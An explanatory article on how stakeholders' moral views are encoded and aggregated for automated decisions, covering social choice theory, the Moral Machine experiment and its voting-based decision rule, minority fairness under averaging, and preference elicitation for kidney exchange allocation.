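# Encoding stakeholders' moral input: how the form of representation shapes aggregation and conflict resolution

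## What it means to encode a moral input

Encoding a moral input means turning a person's or institution's view on a moral question into a formal object that a decision procedure can use. The object may be a ranking of options, a set of rules, a table of weights or a written sentence. A hospital or software company needs such objects whenever several people have a say in one decision, and needs them even more when a machine will decide similar cases later without consulting anyone again. Much of the theory on combining these inputs comes from social choice theory, the study of collective decision procedures. The French thinkers Jean-Charles de Borda and Nicolas de Condorcet began it in the eighteenth century, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951.

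Stakeholders are the people, groups and institutions whose input is meant to count. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer et al., 2026) uses the word for everyone a system affects, including the general public, and not only for parties with money at stake.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the work into three decisions: whose values to include (standing), how to find out what those values are (measurement), and how to combine them into one result (aggregation).

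A self-driving car can go fast, which pleases its passengers, or go slowly, which saves energy and pleases nearly everyone else. If the car learns its driving style from its passengers, people outside it have no standing, even though they breathe its exhaust. The result also depends on how views are measured. Baum imagines an environmentalist who happens to drive fast. A system that observes her driving will infer that she favours speed, while a questionnaire will produce the opposite answer, and either could arguably be her true view. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The rates ranged from minus 6 percent (the future counts for more than the present) to infinity (the future counts for nothing), and much of that spread seems to come from differences in how the researchers measured them.

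Baum uses Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from each exchange with Twitter users, as a cautionary example of aggregation. The users who wrote to it most often influenced it most, and they taught it obscenities. Giving each person one vote might have produced a better result.

Baum's main argument is that designers cannot leave these three decisions to the procedure itself. People can vote to change who gets a vote, but someone must first decide who takes part in that vote. Women in the United States, for example, first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. Bachmann and colleagues propose letting the public decide how much weight each group of stakeholders gets, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers. That may well be fairer than leaving the decision to engineers, but someone still has to choose the council and its voting rule.

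Designers choose the encoding at the measurement step. Most of the problems it causes appear when they combine the inputs and find that the encoding lacks information their preferred aggregation rule requires.

### Forms a moral input can take

The car can illustrate six encodings.

- A view is a bare verdict on a case: "the car should drive slowly."
- A duty is a consideration that counts for or against an act and that others can outweigh. The duty not to pollute counts against speed, and the duty to get an injured passenger to hospital may outweigh it.
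- A norm is a conditional rule about what is obligatory or permitted, or about what counts as what: "if a passenger is in medical danger, the car may drive fast", or "a suspected stroke counts as medical danger".
- A value system combines judgments of how far each option serves each value with the importance of each value. Fast driving might score high on punctuality and low on clean air, with clean air weighing twice as much.
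- A written principle is a sentence in ordinary language, such as "prefer the driving style that burdens outsiders least", which a person or a machine must then interpret.
- An ethical theory ranks options by a general account of right and wrong. Utilitarianism would rank the speeds by the total welfare of everyone they affect.

A view contains only an answer, while the other five contain some of what leads to an answer. In *Engineering Moral Machines*, Fisher, List and colleagues report on a 2016 seminar whose participants compared ways of writing down what leads to an answer. Logics of obligation can express duties and norms without committing anyone to judging acts by their consequences. Utility functions suit utilitarianism and related theories. A third proposal, by Franz Dietrich and Christian List, splits a moral theory into a statement of which properties of an option matter in which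 context and a ranking of sets of those properties. Participants also noted that competing theories can recommend exactly the same acts and still differ, because a theory covers why to act as well as how. They left open whether a machine needs to get the "why" right. The "why" matters in practice when combining several people's inputs, because people who agree on one case for different reasons may well disagree on the next.

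### What people can disagree about

Kevin Baum (not Seth Baum, the author of the three-way division) and Marija Slavkovik describe a case in which many kinds of disagreement can arise at once. In their 2025 paper, *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, a moderation system must decide whether to remove or keep a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph, a famous picture of a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War.

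Two stakeholders may disagree about the verdict, which here is whether to remove the post. They may agree to keep it but for different reasons, one because the picture documents the horror of war and the other only because it is in the public domain. They may hold the same values but disagree about priority, such as whether dignity comes before historical memory. They may both put dignity first but interpret it differently. One may think the dignity of the woman in the picture, who is still alive, calls for hiding it, while the other thinks it calls for showing what happened to her. Finally, they may disagree about classification, such as whether a rule against nude images of children covers this photograph, or whether taking it down counts as censorship.

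Someone who collects only views will find the first kind of conflict and miss the rest. Duties and norms reveal differing reasons. Value systems reveal differing priorities, but if two people interpret "dignity" differently, a column with that heading treats their interpretations as the same unless somebody asks what they mean. Disputes over classification show up in norms about what counts as what. In other encodings, they tend to be hidden by the description of the case, which the designer writes before any stakeholder answers. Richer encodings therefore catch more conflicts, but they require asking each person more questions and defining more categories in advance.

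Disagreement can also enter when a single stakeholder's considerations come together. Baum and Slavkovik mark each option as good, bad or neutral on three features of the photograph:

| Option | Naked child | Public domain | Historical document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | good | neutral | bad |
| Keep | bad | good | good |

Counting the good marks favours keeping the post, by two to one. If each option takes the score of its most decisive feature, and that feature is history for removal and the naked child for keeping, both options are bad. A rule that permits any option with two good marks allows only keeping, while a rule that lets any bad mark veto an option allows neither. Someone has to combine the marks in some way under any encoding. When the system collects views, each stakeholder does this privately and the designer never learns how. This is why Baum and Slavkovik conclude that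 aggregating people's opinions moves the moral weighing elsewhere rather than replacing it.

### Rules that need only rankings

A profile is the collection of all stakeholders' inputs, and an aggregation rule is a function that turns any profile into a collective result. The oldest rules take rankings as input. Under majority comparison, one option beats another if more people rank it higher than lower. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats or ties with every other option. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of majority comparisons they win. The Borda count gives an option one point each time a voter ranks another option below it, then adds up the points from all voters.

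These rules can produce different results from the same ballots. The following profile of fifteen people is from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, with the options renamed.

| Rank | 1 person | 6 people | 8 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | B | A | C |
| Second | A | C | A |
| Third | C | D | B |
| Fourth | D | B | D |

C beats A by eight to seven and beats B and D easily, so it is the Condorcet winner and also wins under Copeland. It wins the Borda count too, by 37 points to 36 for A. If the one voter in the first column submits the ranking A, B, D, C instead, C remains the Condorcet winner, but A wins the Borda count by 37 to 36, even though no voter has changed how they rank A against C. The voter who switched already preferred A to C, so they had a motive to submit the false ranking.

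Condorcet found a worse problem with majority comparison. If three people rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. There is therefore no Condorcet winner, and both the Copeland rule and the Borda count give a three-way tie. Baum suggests considering strength of preference here. If the first two people only slightly prefer B to C and the third strongly prefers C, then C may be the best choice. Scores can record this information, which rankings leave out, provided that different people's scores are comparable.

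### What scores mean

Two rules for combining scores are very common. The sum rule picks the option with the largest total, which is utilitarianism if the scores measure welfare. The maximin rule picks the option whose lowest individual score is highest. Suppose Ana gives option A a 10 and option B a 4, while Ben gives A a 3 and B a 7. The table shows what both rules pick when the scores change but each person's ranking stays the same.

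| Change to the scores | A (Ana, Ben) | B (Ana, Ben) | Larger sum | Larger minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 3 | 4, 7 | A, 13 to 11 | B, 4 to 3 |
| Double Ben's scores | 10, 6 | 4, 14 | B, 18 to 16 | A, 6 to 4 |
| Add 5 to Ben's scores | 10, 8 | 4, 12 | A, 18 to 16 | A, 8 to 4 |
| Lower every 10 to 7.5 | 7.5, 3 | 4, 7 | B, 11 to 10.5 | B, 4 to 3 |

Doubling Ben's scores reverses which option has the higher sum. If the size of Ben's points can't be compared with the size of Ana's, the first two rows carry the same information, and any difference in their results comes only from the choice of units. Social choice theorists call a statement meaningful when its truth doesn't change under any rescaling that preserves the information in the inputs. Adding 5 to Ben's scores doesn't change the ranking by sum, because the gap between his scores for the two options stays at 4 points, but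 it reverses the ranking by maximin, which depends on who scores lower than whom. Compressing the top of a scale that both people share preserves the order of all four scores, and therefore the maximin ranking, but reverses the ranking by sum.

Four assumptions about the information matter most. The table gives them with the rescalings that each allows, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

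| What the scores record | Rescalings that lose nothing | Rule this supports |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings only | Any order-preserving change, separately for each person | Majority comparison, Copeland, Borda |
| Differences within one person | A separate multiplier and constant for each person | Still no meaningful sum or maximin |
| Differences comparable across people | One multiplier for all, a separate constant for each | Sum of scores |
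| Levels comparable across people | Any order-preserving change, the same for all | Maximin |

Amartya Sen, who built this framework, gives some of its history in his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen, 1999). By his account, the utilitarian economists had relied on comparing different people's gains and losses, information that Condorcet and Borda had not directly used. In the 1930s, Lionel Robbins and others persuaded economists that such comparisons had no scientific basis ("Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind"). Welfare economics then had only rankings to work with, the same information a ballot contains.

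Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, describes how the information that can be compared across people limits the choice of aggregation rule. If only differences in welfare can be compared, the rules that meet Arrow's conditions (given below) are weighted sums, and requiring equal treatment makes the weights equal. If only levels of welfare can be compared, equal treatment leaves rules that depend only on the welfare of the person at one position in the order from worst-off to best-off. Also requiring that worse-off people count for at least as much as better-off people makes that position the lowest, which gives maximin.

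Moral scores raise a difficulty that welfare scores mostly do not. Baum points out that many people hold protected values, which they refuse to trade against anything. If one person thinks heavy pollution is categorically wrong and another thinks it is categorically wrong to restrict how people drive, measuring the strength of their views may give infinity for both. A designer can cap the scores, but the capped scores would be an inaccurate record of what both people believe.

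### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked which rules could turn rankings into a collective ranking while meeting five conditions.

- Universal domain: the rule accepts every possible profile of complete and transitive rankings. (Transitive means that anyone who puts A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also puts A at least as high as C.)
- Ordering: the collective ranking is always complete and transitive too.
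- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always become the collective ones, whatever everybody else prefers.

He proved that with three or more options and two or more people, no rule satisfies all five conditions. Majority comparison fails only the ordering condition, because it can produce cycles. The Borda count fails independence, as the example of the fifteen voters showed. The theorem does not require the rankings to be preferences, so it also applies to a single person trying to reconcile several conflicting rankings of values.

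One way to avoid this problem is to give up universal domain. Majority comparison never produces a cycle if the options lie along a line, as driving speeds do, and each person likes options less the further they are from their favourite. With an odd number of people, the middle person's favourite is then a Condorcet winner. Preferences over speeds fit this pattern well, but preferences over duties of quite different kinds probably do not.

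The other way to escape the impossibility is to collect richer input, but not every kind works. Sen proved that the impossibility remains if we record differences within each person without comparing them across people. Roberts explains that the size of one person's gap between A and B is informative only when compared with that person's gap to a third option, which the independence condition forbids us to consider. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) shows this algebraically. Because a straight line runs through any two points, multiplying a person's scores for A and B by one number and adding another can reproduce any order-preserving change to them. The scores for a single pair therefore give no more information than the person's ranking of the two options.

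Comparisons across people remove the impossibility. If differences in scores are comparable across people, summing the scores satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, restated for scores. If levels are comparable, maximin does too. A cruder comparison is also enough. If everyone's scores share a meaningful zero, such as a poverty line, a rule can rank options by how few people fall below it and use one fixed person's scores to break ties. The claim that comparing people is strictly necessary is still debated. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023), an article in the *Journal of Philosophy*, argues that it fails on a narrow reading but holds on a broader one.

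The escape is narrow, even when both levels and differences are comparable. Suppose a two-person group judges the scores (10, 10) exactly as good as (8, 14). Roberts shows that any meaningful rule must then also judge (10, 10) as good as (9, 12) and as good as (6, 18), because each of these comparisons is a permitted rescaling of the first. So a group cannot tolerate small inequalities and become stricter as they widen, unless its scores are tied to a fixed standard outside the group. Roberts also offers a more favorable interpretation of the Borda count, as a sum of guessed scores. A utilitarian who sees only rankings has no reason to think any one step in a ranking is larger than another, and may as well treat all the steps as equal. Adding up these equal steps gives the Borda count.

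Few people want to give up the Pareto condition, which Blackorby and Bossert also state in a stronger form, under which an option is better if at least one person gains and nobody loses. The Pareto condition too depends on what the encoding contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two men who both prefer fighting a duel to not fighting, each because he overestimates his chances of winning. They agree, but their reasons cannot both be sound. A designer who recorded only their preferences would apply the Pareto condition and approve the duel.

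When moral input is encoded as rules or sentences, a majority vote on each principle separately can produce a contradictory set of principles, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. If the inputs are whole ethical theories, it is again unclear whether their scales are comparable.

### Tractability

A rule can be meaningful and satisfy attractive conditions but still be useless because nobody can compute its result. A procedure is tractable if the computation and data it needs stay manageable as the number of people and options grows. The Borda count is tractable because it only requires reading each ballot once and adding up points.

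The Kemeny rule, the standard contrast, extends majority comparison to avoid cycles by choosing the collective ranking that disagrees least with the ballots. A ranking's disagreement is the number of times a voter puts a pair of options in the opposite order, added up over all voters and pairs. Scoring one ranking is easy, but there are 120 possible rankings of five options, 3,628,800 of ten, and more than two quintillion of twenty. Although shortcuts help in many real elections, the general problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems for which nobody has found one. This doesn't matter with five options, but with hundreds of candidate rules or answers, a designer will usually have to accept an approximation or use another rule.

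Computational difficulty sometimes helps prevent cheating, because a cheating voter must work out which false ranking would get them a better result. An experiment by Glenn Harrison and Tanga McDaniel suggests that people find this hard under the Kemeny rule.

Collecting enough data can be a bigger obstacle than computing power. Comparing every pair among twenty options takes 190 questions per person. A value system that scores those options on ten values takes 200 scores per person, and each person must also say how much each value matters. Participants in the seminar that Fisher and colleagues describe raised a related point about moral theories. They noted that a machine never has complete information or unlimited time, and asked whether simple rules might therefore do better than trying to calculate the best outcome.

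## Choices between crash victims: the Moral Machine

The simplest encoding records only a person's views, as choices between two outcomes. The best-known collection of such choices comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the MIT Media Lab launched in June 2016 to ask the public how self-driving cars should behave in crashes that will kill someone whatever the car does. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that crashes are rare in driving data, so a system trained on that data alone may have too few examples to learn how to respond.

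### What players chose

Each dilemma on the site shows a car whose brakes have failed. If the car stays on course, it kills one group of one to five characters. If it swerves, it kills another. The player clicks on the outcome they prefer. The site fills the groups from twenty characters, including a pregnant woman, a male executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Each session has thirteen dilemmas. One is completely random, and the other twelve test six contrasts twice each: sex, age, fitness, social status, species and number of characters. The site also varies which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

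*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. More than 2.3 million people took part, according to the accepted manuscript. For each attribute, the researchers calculated how much more often players spared characters with it than characters with its opposite, averaged over everything else in the scene. Players spared the young 49 percentage points more often than the elderly. Along with age, the strongest preferences were for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer. Players had weaker preferences for women over men, fit people over large people and executives over homeless people.

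These averages do not show how much players disagreed. A gap of 10 points could mean that everyone leans slightly the same way, or that 55 percent always choose one side and 45 percent always choose the other. Awad and colleagues looked for such splits among the 492,921 players who filled in a survey about themselves. They found no groups with opposite preferences when they divided players by age, education, sex, income, politics or religion. For example, men and women both tended to spare women, though women did so more strongly.

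Countries differed more, and the researchers found three clusters among the 130 with at least a hundred players. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster, made up of Latin America and some countries with French influence, had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger preference for women.

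Some of these preferences conflict with the 2017 guidance of a German government commission on automated driving, which ruled out any distinction based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues do not think policymakers must side with the public, but they warn of a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. They also caution that the players volunteered, and probably resemble the internet-connected, tech-savvy public more than any country's population.

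### From clicks to a decision rule

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) turns the clicks into a procedure a car could run. The researchers meant it only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle what to do. Their data contained 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 players, or about fourteen per player, and they treat each player as a voter.

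They first describe each outcome with 23 features: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, the number of each of the twenty characters, and the total number of characters.

They then fit a Thurstone-Mosteller model to each voter. The model has a weight for every feature, and an outcome's score, β·x, is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. In the model, a voter's judgment varies randomly from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve. The probability that the voter picks outcome x over outcome z is therefore Φ(β·(x − z)), where Φ converts the gap in scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50 percent and a gap of 1 gives 84 percent. They choose the weights that make the voter's actual answers most likely.

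Next they average each feature's weight across all the voters. When the car faces a new dilemma, it scores each outcome with the average weights and picks the one with the highest score. Here is an invented case with two voters, in which swerving kills one adult, and staying on course kills one elderly person and a dog.

| | Adult | Elderly person | Dog | Score for swerving | Score for staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
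| Ana | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Ben | −0.8 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Average | −0.8 | −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.8 | −1.0 |

Ana would stay and Ben would swerve, so a vote would be tied. The average favours swerving because Ben's gap is larger than Ana's. Averaging weights is equivalent to the sum rule, and it makes sense only if the sizes of Ana's and Ben's gaps are comparable. The model makes them comparable by giving everyone's judgment the same amount of random variation. The size of a gap then reflects how predictable a voter is, with Ana predicted to stay 58 percent of the time and Ben to swerve 73 percent of the time. People who answer consistently therefore get more influence than people who waver, but consistency seems a doubtful measure of how much a moral question matters to someone.

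Noothigattu and colleagues tested the fitting step on simulated voters whose true weights they knew. They measured how often the learned weights produced the same winner as the true weights in dilemmas with five options. With ten features, the winners matched 84.3 percent of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4 percent after 100. Real players had answered only about fourteen comparisons, and with twenty features, which is closer to the real case, the winners matched just 74.6 percent of the time even after 30.

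Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaging step on the real data. In 3,000 dilemmas, they compared the choice made with the average weights against a Borda count over the separate voter models, which they estimated by sampling. The two agreed in 98.2 percent of dilemmas with two options and 95.1 percent of those with ten. Averaging therefore loses little once the voter models exist, but this test doesn't show whether the models match the voters. The researchers say they could not check that in the same way on this data, because nobody knows what 1.3 million people would have chosen.

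More answers per person would help. Some of the same researchers worked on a system that decides which organisations receive donated food from 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90 percent accuracy.

### Why the voting rules agree

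Because voting rules can pick different winners from the same votes, a designer would normally have to choose one rule and defend it. Noothigattu and colleagues avoid this with a condition they call swap-dominance. Option A swap-dominates option B if, for every ranking that puts A above B, at least as many voters hold that ranking as hold the same ranking with A and B swapped. The following profile of twenty voters, scaled up from one of their examples, meets the condition.

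| Ranking | Voters | Same ranking with A and B exchanged | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 7 | B, A, C | 7 |
| A, C, B | 2 | B, C, A | 2 |
| C, A, B | 2 | C, B, A | 0 |

A also swap-dominates C. It wins the Borda count with 27 points to 25 for B and 8 for C, and it wins under Copeland because it beats B eleven to nine. If only first places count, A and B tie with nine each. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that an option that swap-dominates all the others wins or ties for first place under any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and ensures an option is never worse off for rising in someone's ranking. Nearly all familiar voting rules meet these conditions.

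In the earlier example of fifteen voters, where changing one ballot was enough to make the Borda count and Copeland disagree, neither of the two leading options swap-dominates the other. The same will often be true in real populations. In a population described by a single Thurstone-Mosteller model, however, the option with the higher score always swap-dominates the one with the lower score. The voting rules agree because the averaging step has already replaced 1.3 million voters with one typical voter plus random variation, and the theorem applies to that simplified population. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a mixture of several typical voters might describe people more accurately, and acknowledge that their theory of aggregation would then no longer apply.

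The simplification does make aggregation fast. The car stores 23 weights and computes one score per option, which takes a split second however many people voted. The choices are also stable, meaning that removing a losing option never changes the winner. The Borda count doesn't guarantee this for ballots in general.

### What the weights leave out

A click records a player's choice but not the reason for it. Two players may both save a girl over an old man, one because she has more years to live and the other because she crossed on a green light. The players' other answers can distinguish these reasons, since age and legality are both features, but a reason that matches no feature is lost. Awad and colleagues mention that some players may have followed a rule such as always letting the car go straight. The 22 features do not include whether the car swerves, so such a player's answers would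 be fitted with weights on men, women and dogs, even though the player never considered them.

In these models, absolute prohibitions become finite weights. Suppose 40 percent of voters believe, like the German commission, that a car must never choose by age. The site does not let them refuse a dilemma, so they choose on other grounds, and their models show no preference between young and old. Averaging their models with everyone else's shrinks the preference for the young by 40 percent. The car will still choose by age whenever the other features balance, which those voters wanted to forbid.

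Players also can choose only between the outcomes on the screen. Every outcome is certain death for one group and certain survival for the other, which Awad and colleagues call technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. Someone who thinks that strangers deserve equal chances might want the car to choose at random, but the game doesn't offer that option. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study preferences about the decision rule as a whole. A person may want cars not to harm a protected group disproportionately, but whether sparing one pedestrian serves that aim depends on whom the cars spare in other cases. Flanigan and Si prove that the strongest preferences of this kind cannot be detected from comparisons of single cases, so a better fitting method could not recover them.

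An average of preferences may also lack moral authority. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise from careless or badly informed answers to cancel out. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) contrasts this hope with a famous contest in which the average of many guesses came very close to the true weight of an ox. Anyone could check that weight, but moral questions have no such answer. Averaging also cannot remove a prejudice that most people share, and the paper gives the example of hostility to Roma people in parts of Europe. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects to a related model of the Moral Machine data on similar grounds, because the utilities that model infers measure what individuals prefer, not what is valuable in itself. Noothigattu and colleagues could answer that they want designers to add ethical and legal principles over time, and to use the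 public's choice only where those principles give no decision.

### The majority objection

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, ask how averaging affects a minority. Their model has two groups, and everyone within a group has the same weights. Since only the ratios between weights affect a ranking, they treat each group's weights as an arrow of length one. Groups whose arrows point the same way rank every pair of outcomes alike, and groups whose arrows point in opposite directions disagree about every pair. If outcomes are spread evenly in all directions, the share of cases in dispute is the angle between the two arrows divided by 180 degrees. The share of those disputes decided in the minority's favor is the angle between the average arrow and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. The formula gives the following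 results for a minority of 30 percent.

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% |

The minority always wins less than its 30 percent share, and it loses most heavily where the groups disagree most. The majority's arrow is longer after weighting by population, so when the two arrows point in nearly opposite directions, the minority's arrow mostly shortens the average and barely changes its direction.

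The result is worse if people report false weights to influence the average. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average point exactly where the majority truly wants. Feffer and colleagues look for equilibria, which are pairs of reports where neither group can do better by changing its own. With a 30 percent minority, an equilibrium exists whenever the groups are less than about 155 degrees apart, and in every equilibrium the majority wins all the disputes. At wider angles, there is no equilibrium.

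They consider two other rules. Taking the median of each weight removes any individual's incentive to lie, but in their model the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Drawing one voter at random and using that person's weights lets the minority win exactly 30 percent of disputes on average, and nobody gains by lying. But many people would object to leaving life-and-death policy to a single draw.

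Defenders of averaging can reply that it gives this minority some influence when people report their preferences honestly, whereas an ordinary majority vote on each case would give it none. They can also argue that the groups may be closer together in practice than in the worst rows of the table. Demographic groups in the Moral Machine survey differed in the strength of their preferences but not the direction, and when the angle between groups is small, the minority's share is almost proportional to its size. That evidence is limited because it compares the averages of large groups, and a minority with a quite different outlook can be spread across all of them. Feffer and colleagues add that variation within groups would not remove the problem.

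The worry about lying remains for the Moral Machine, though it looks weaker because the website has over a million players, who answer about fourteen questions each and cannot enter weights directly. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that individuals can lie effectively without conspiring if they know the sizes of the groups and which way the average leans, and the Moral Machine shows players how their priorities compare with everyone else's after each session. A few dozen stakeholders who know each other, as in a charity, could work out the group sizes and the direction of the average more easily.

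Another option is to change the aggregation rule. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) propose rules that share out wins over many decisions. Roughly, if 30 percent of voters always agree, they should get their way in at least 30 percent of decisions. The researchers trained a separate model on each country's Moral Machine answers and let the models vote on new dilemmas. This spread satisfaction much more equally than one model trained on answers from all the countries, except where the countries already had very similar preferences. However, two identical crashes can end differently under these rules because a group was owed a win by the time of the second, and the victim's family would find that hard to accept. The method seems better suited to allocating food or hiring staff, where people are used to taking turns.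 It also doesn't help minorities within a country, because each country still votes as one averaged model.

### Later uses of the method

*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the theory to other kinds of dominance, including one where an option dominates another if a majority prefers it. Many well-known voting rules still select the dominating option. The paper also raises the problem of people voting several times under false names, which matters for any system that collects input from an open website.

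In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options society should accept at all, rather than which option should win. One of their rules gives minorities a limited veto. A group containing a fifth of the voters can block a policy if all its members disapprove of it and the options that every member prefers to it make up more than four-fifths of the total. The researchers tested this rule in 60 trials, with 137 voters choosing among 100 randomly generated policies, using voter weights learned from Moral Machine dilemmas. In every trial, the veto alone let through some policy that fewer than half the voters approved. A version that makes blocking easier when a policy has few supporters prevented this. Every trial also contained at least one policy that all 137 voters approved, which suggests fairly mild disagreement. However, Dong and colleagues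 generated the approvals from the learned weights rather than asking people what they would accept.

Other researchers have replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) describes a small network that predicts Moral Machine choices with 77 percent accuracy. The researchers traced its bias against criminals to one component, and they suggest a designer could adjust that component without collecting new data. Before making such a change, someone would still have to decide which of the public's preferences count as biases.

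Researchers also use the averaged answers to evaluate language models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) tests each model on up to 10,000 dilemmas and calculates its preference on each of the nine attributes. It then measures the distance between these preferences and the human averages of 2018, treating a shorter distance as better alignment. On this measure, a model that ignores social status, as the German commission would require, scores worse than one that favours the rich as much as the average player did.

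## Who should get a kidney: weights on patient features and conflict within one person

Averaging the weights of a million voters makes sense only if each voter's weights capture what that voter thinks. The Moral Machine data could not show whether they do, because a typical player answered about fourteen questions on a single occasion. Researchers who study kidney allocation have worked with far fewer people but asked each participant many more questions. They have also repeated the same questions on other days, let participants decline to choose, and interviewed them about their reasons.

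### From pairs of patients to a tiebreaker

Many people who need a kidney have a relative or friend who would give one but is medically incompatible. A kidney exchange lets these pairs swap donors, so that each donor gives to the patient in another pair. Several countries use algorithms to find the swaps, and committees often set the weights that favour some patients over others. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried to derive those weights from the public's moral judgments.

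The researchers first asked 100 people to name four patient attributes that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not. Among the attributes to consider, age received 80 answers (the instructions had mentioned it as an example), health habits such as drinking received 53, and general health received 44. Dependants came fourth with 18, and the researchers kept only the top three. They gave each attribute two values, producing eight types of patient. Another 289 people then saw all 28 possible pairs and chose which patient in each should receive a single kidney.

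The researchers pooled the 8,092 answers and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which is closely related to the model used for the Moral Machine. Each patient type i has a score pᵢ, and a participant picks i over j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). The last column of the table contains a second set of weights, which they later used as a check.

| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other illness | Fitted score | Evenly spaced weight |
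|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | None | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30 | 5 a day | None | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70 | 1 a month | None | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| 70 | 5 a day | None | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 | 0.993 |

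The model predicts that people pick the first type over the second 81 percent of the time, since 1 / 1.236 is 0.81. These scores, like the Moral Machine weights, reflect how predictable people's choices are, so the result does not mean that saving the first patient is four times as important as saving the second.

Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, ignoring the scores. It then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that reach this number. If two patients could each complete the same swap, the algorithm uses the scores to choose between them. The scores can't be used to justify saving one favoured patient instead of two others, because nobody in the survey had compared different numbers of patients.

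In twenty simulated runs of five years each, the ordinary algorithm and the new one both matched about 61.7 percent of pairs. The ordinary algorithm treated all eight types alike, while the new one matched the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom type. Almost all of the change from the scores was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

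Replacing the fitted scores with the evenly spaced weights also changed very little. In this use, then, only the order of the types mattered, so doubts about what the size of a score means were mostly harmless. Those doubts would matter if an exchange used the scores to weigh two patients of one type against three of another. Freedman and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and say a real exchange would need to involve doctors, patients and donors.

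### The same person on different days

Asking each question only once can't show whether an answer reflects a settled view or a passing one. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had sixty pairs, six of which appeared in every session with the patients and features in a different order. After excluding people who had answered fewer than half the questions, they analysed responses from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

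Stability is the share of times a person picks whichever patient they pick more often, so it ranges from 50 to 100 percent. In the second study, three of the repeated pairs had an obvious answer, and stability on them was at least 99 percent. The other three were controversial. In one, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependants, while the second would gain 20 years, had one dependant, had waited longer and could work more hours afterwards. Average stability on the controversial pairs was between 86 and 88 percent, and some people split their answers evenly. Only 5 of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

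People seem to have changed their answers because the choices were close, not because they were careless. When Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each person's answers, people wavered more on pairs in which the two patients' scores were nearly equal. On the controversial pairs, people also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 11 to 14 seconds against 9 to 10. This wavering is a problem for anyone learning the weights, because close pairs also provide the most information about how someone trades years of life against dependants. Answers to easy pairs are consistent with almost any plausible weights.

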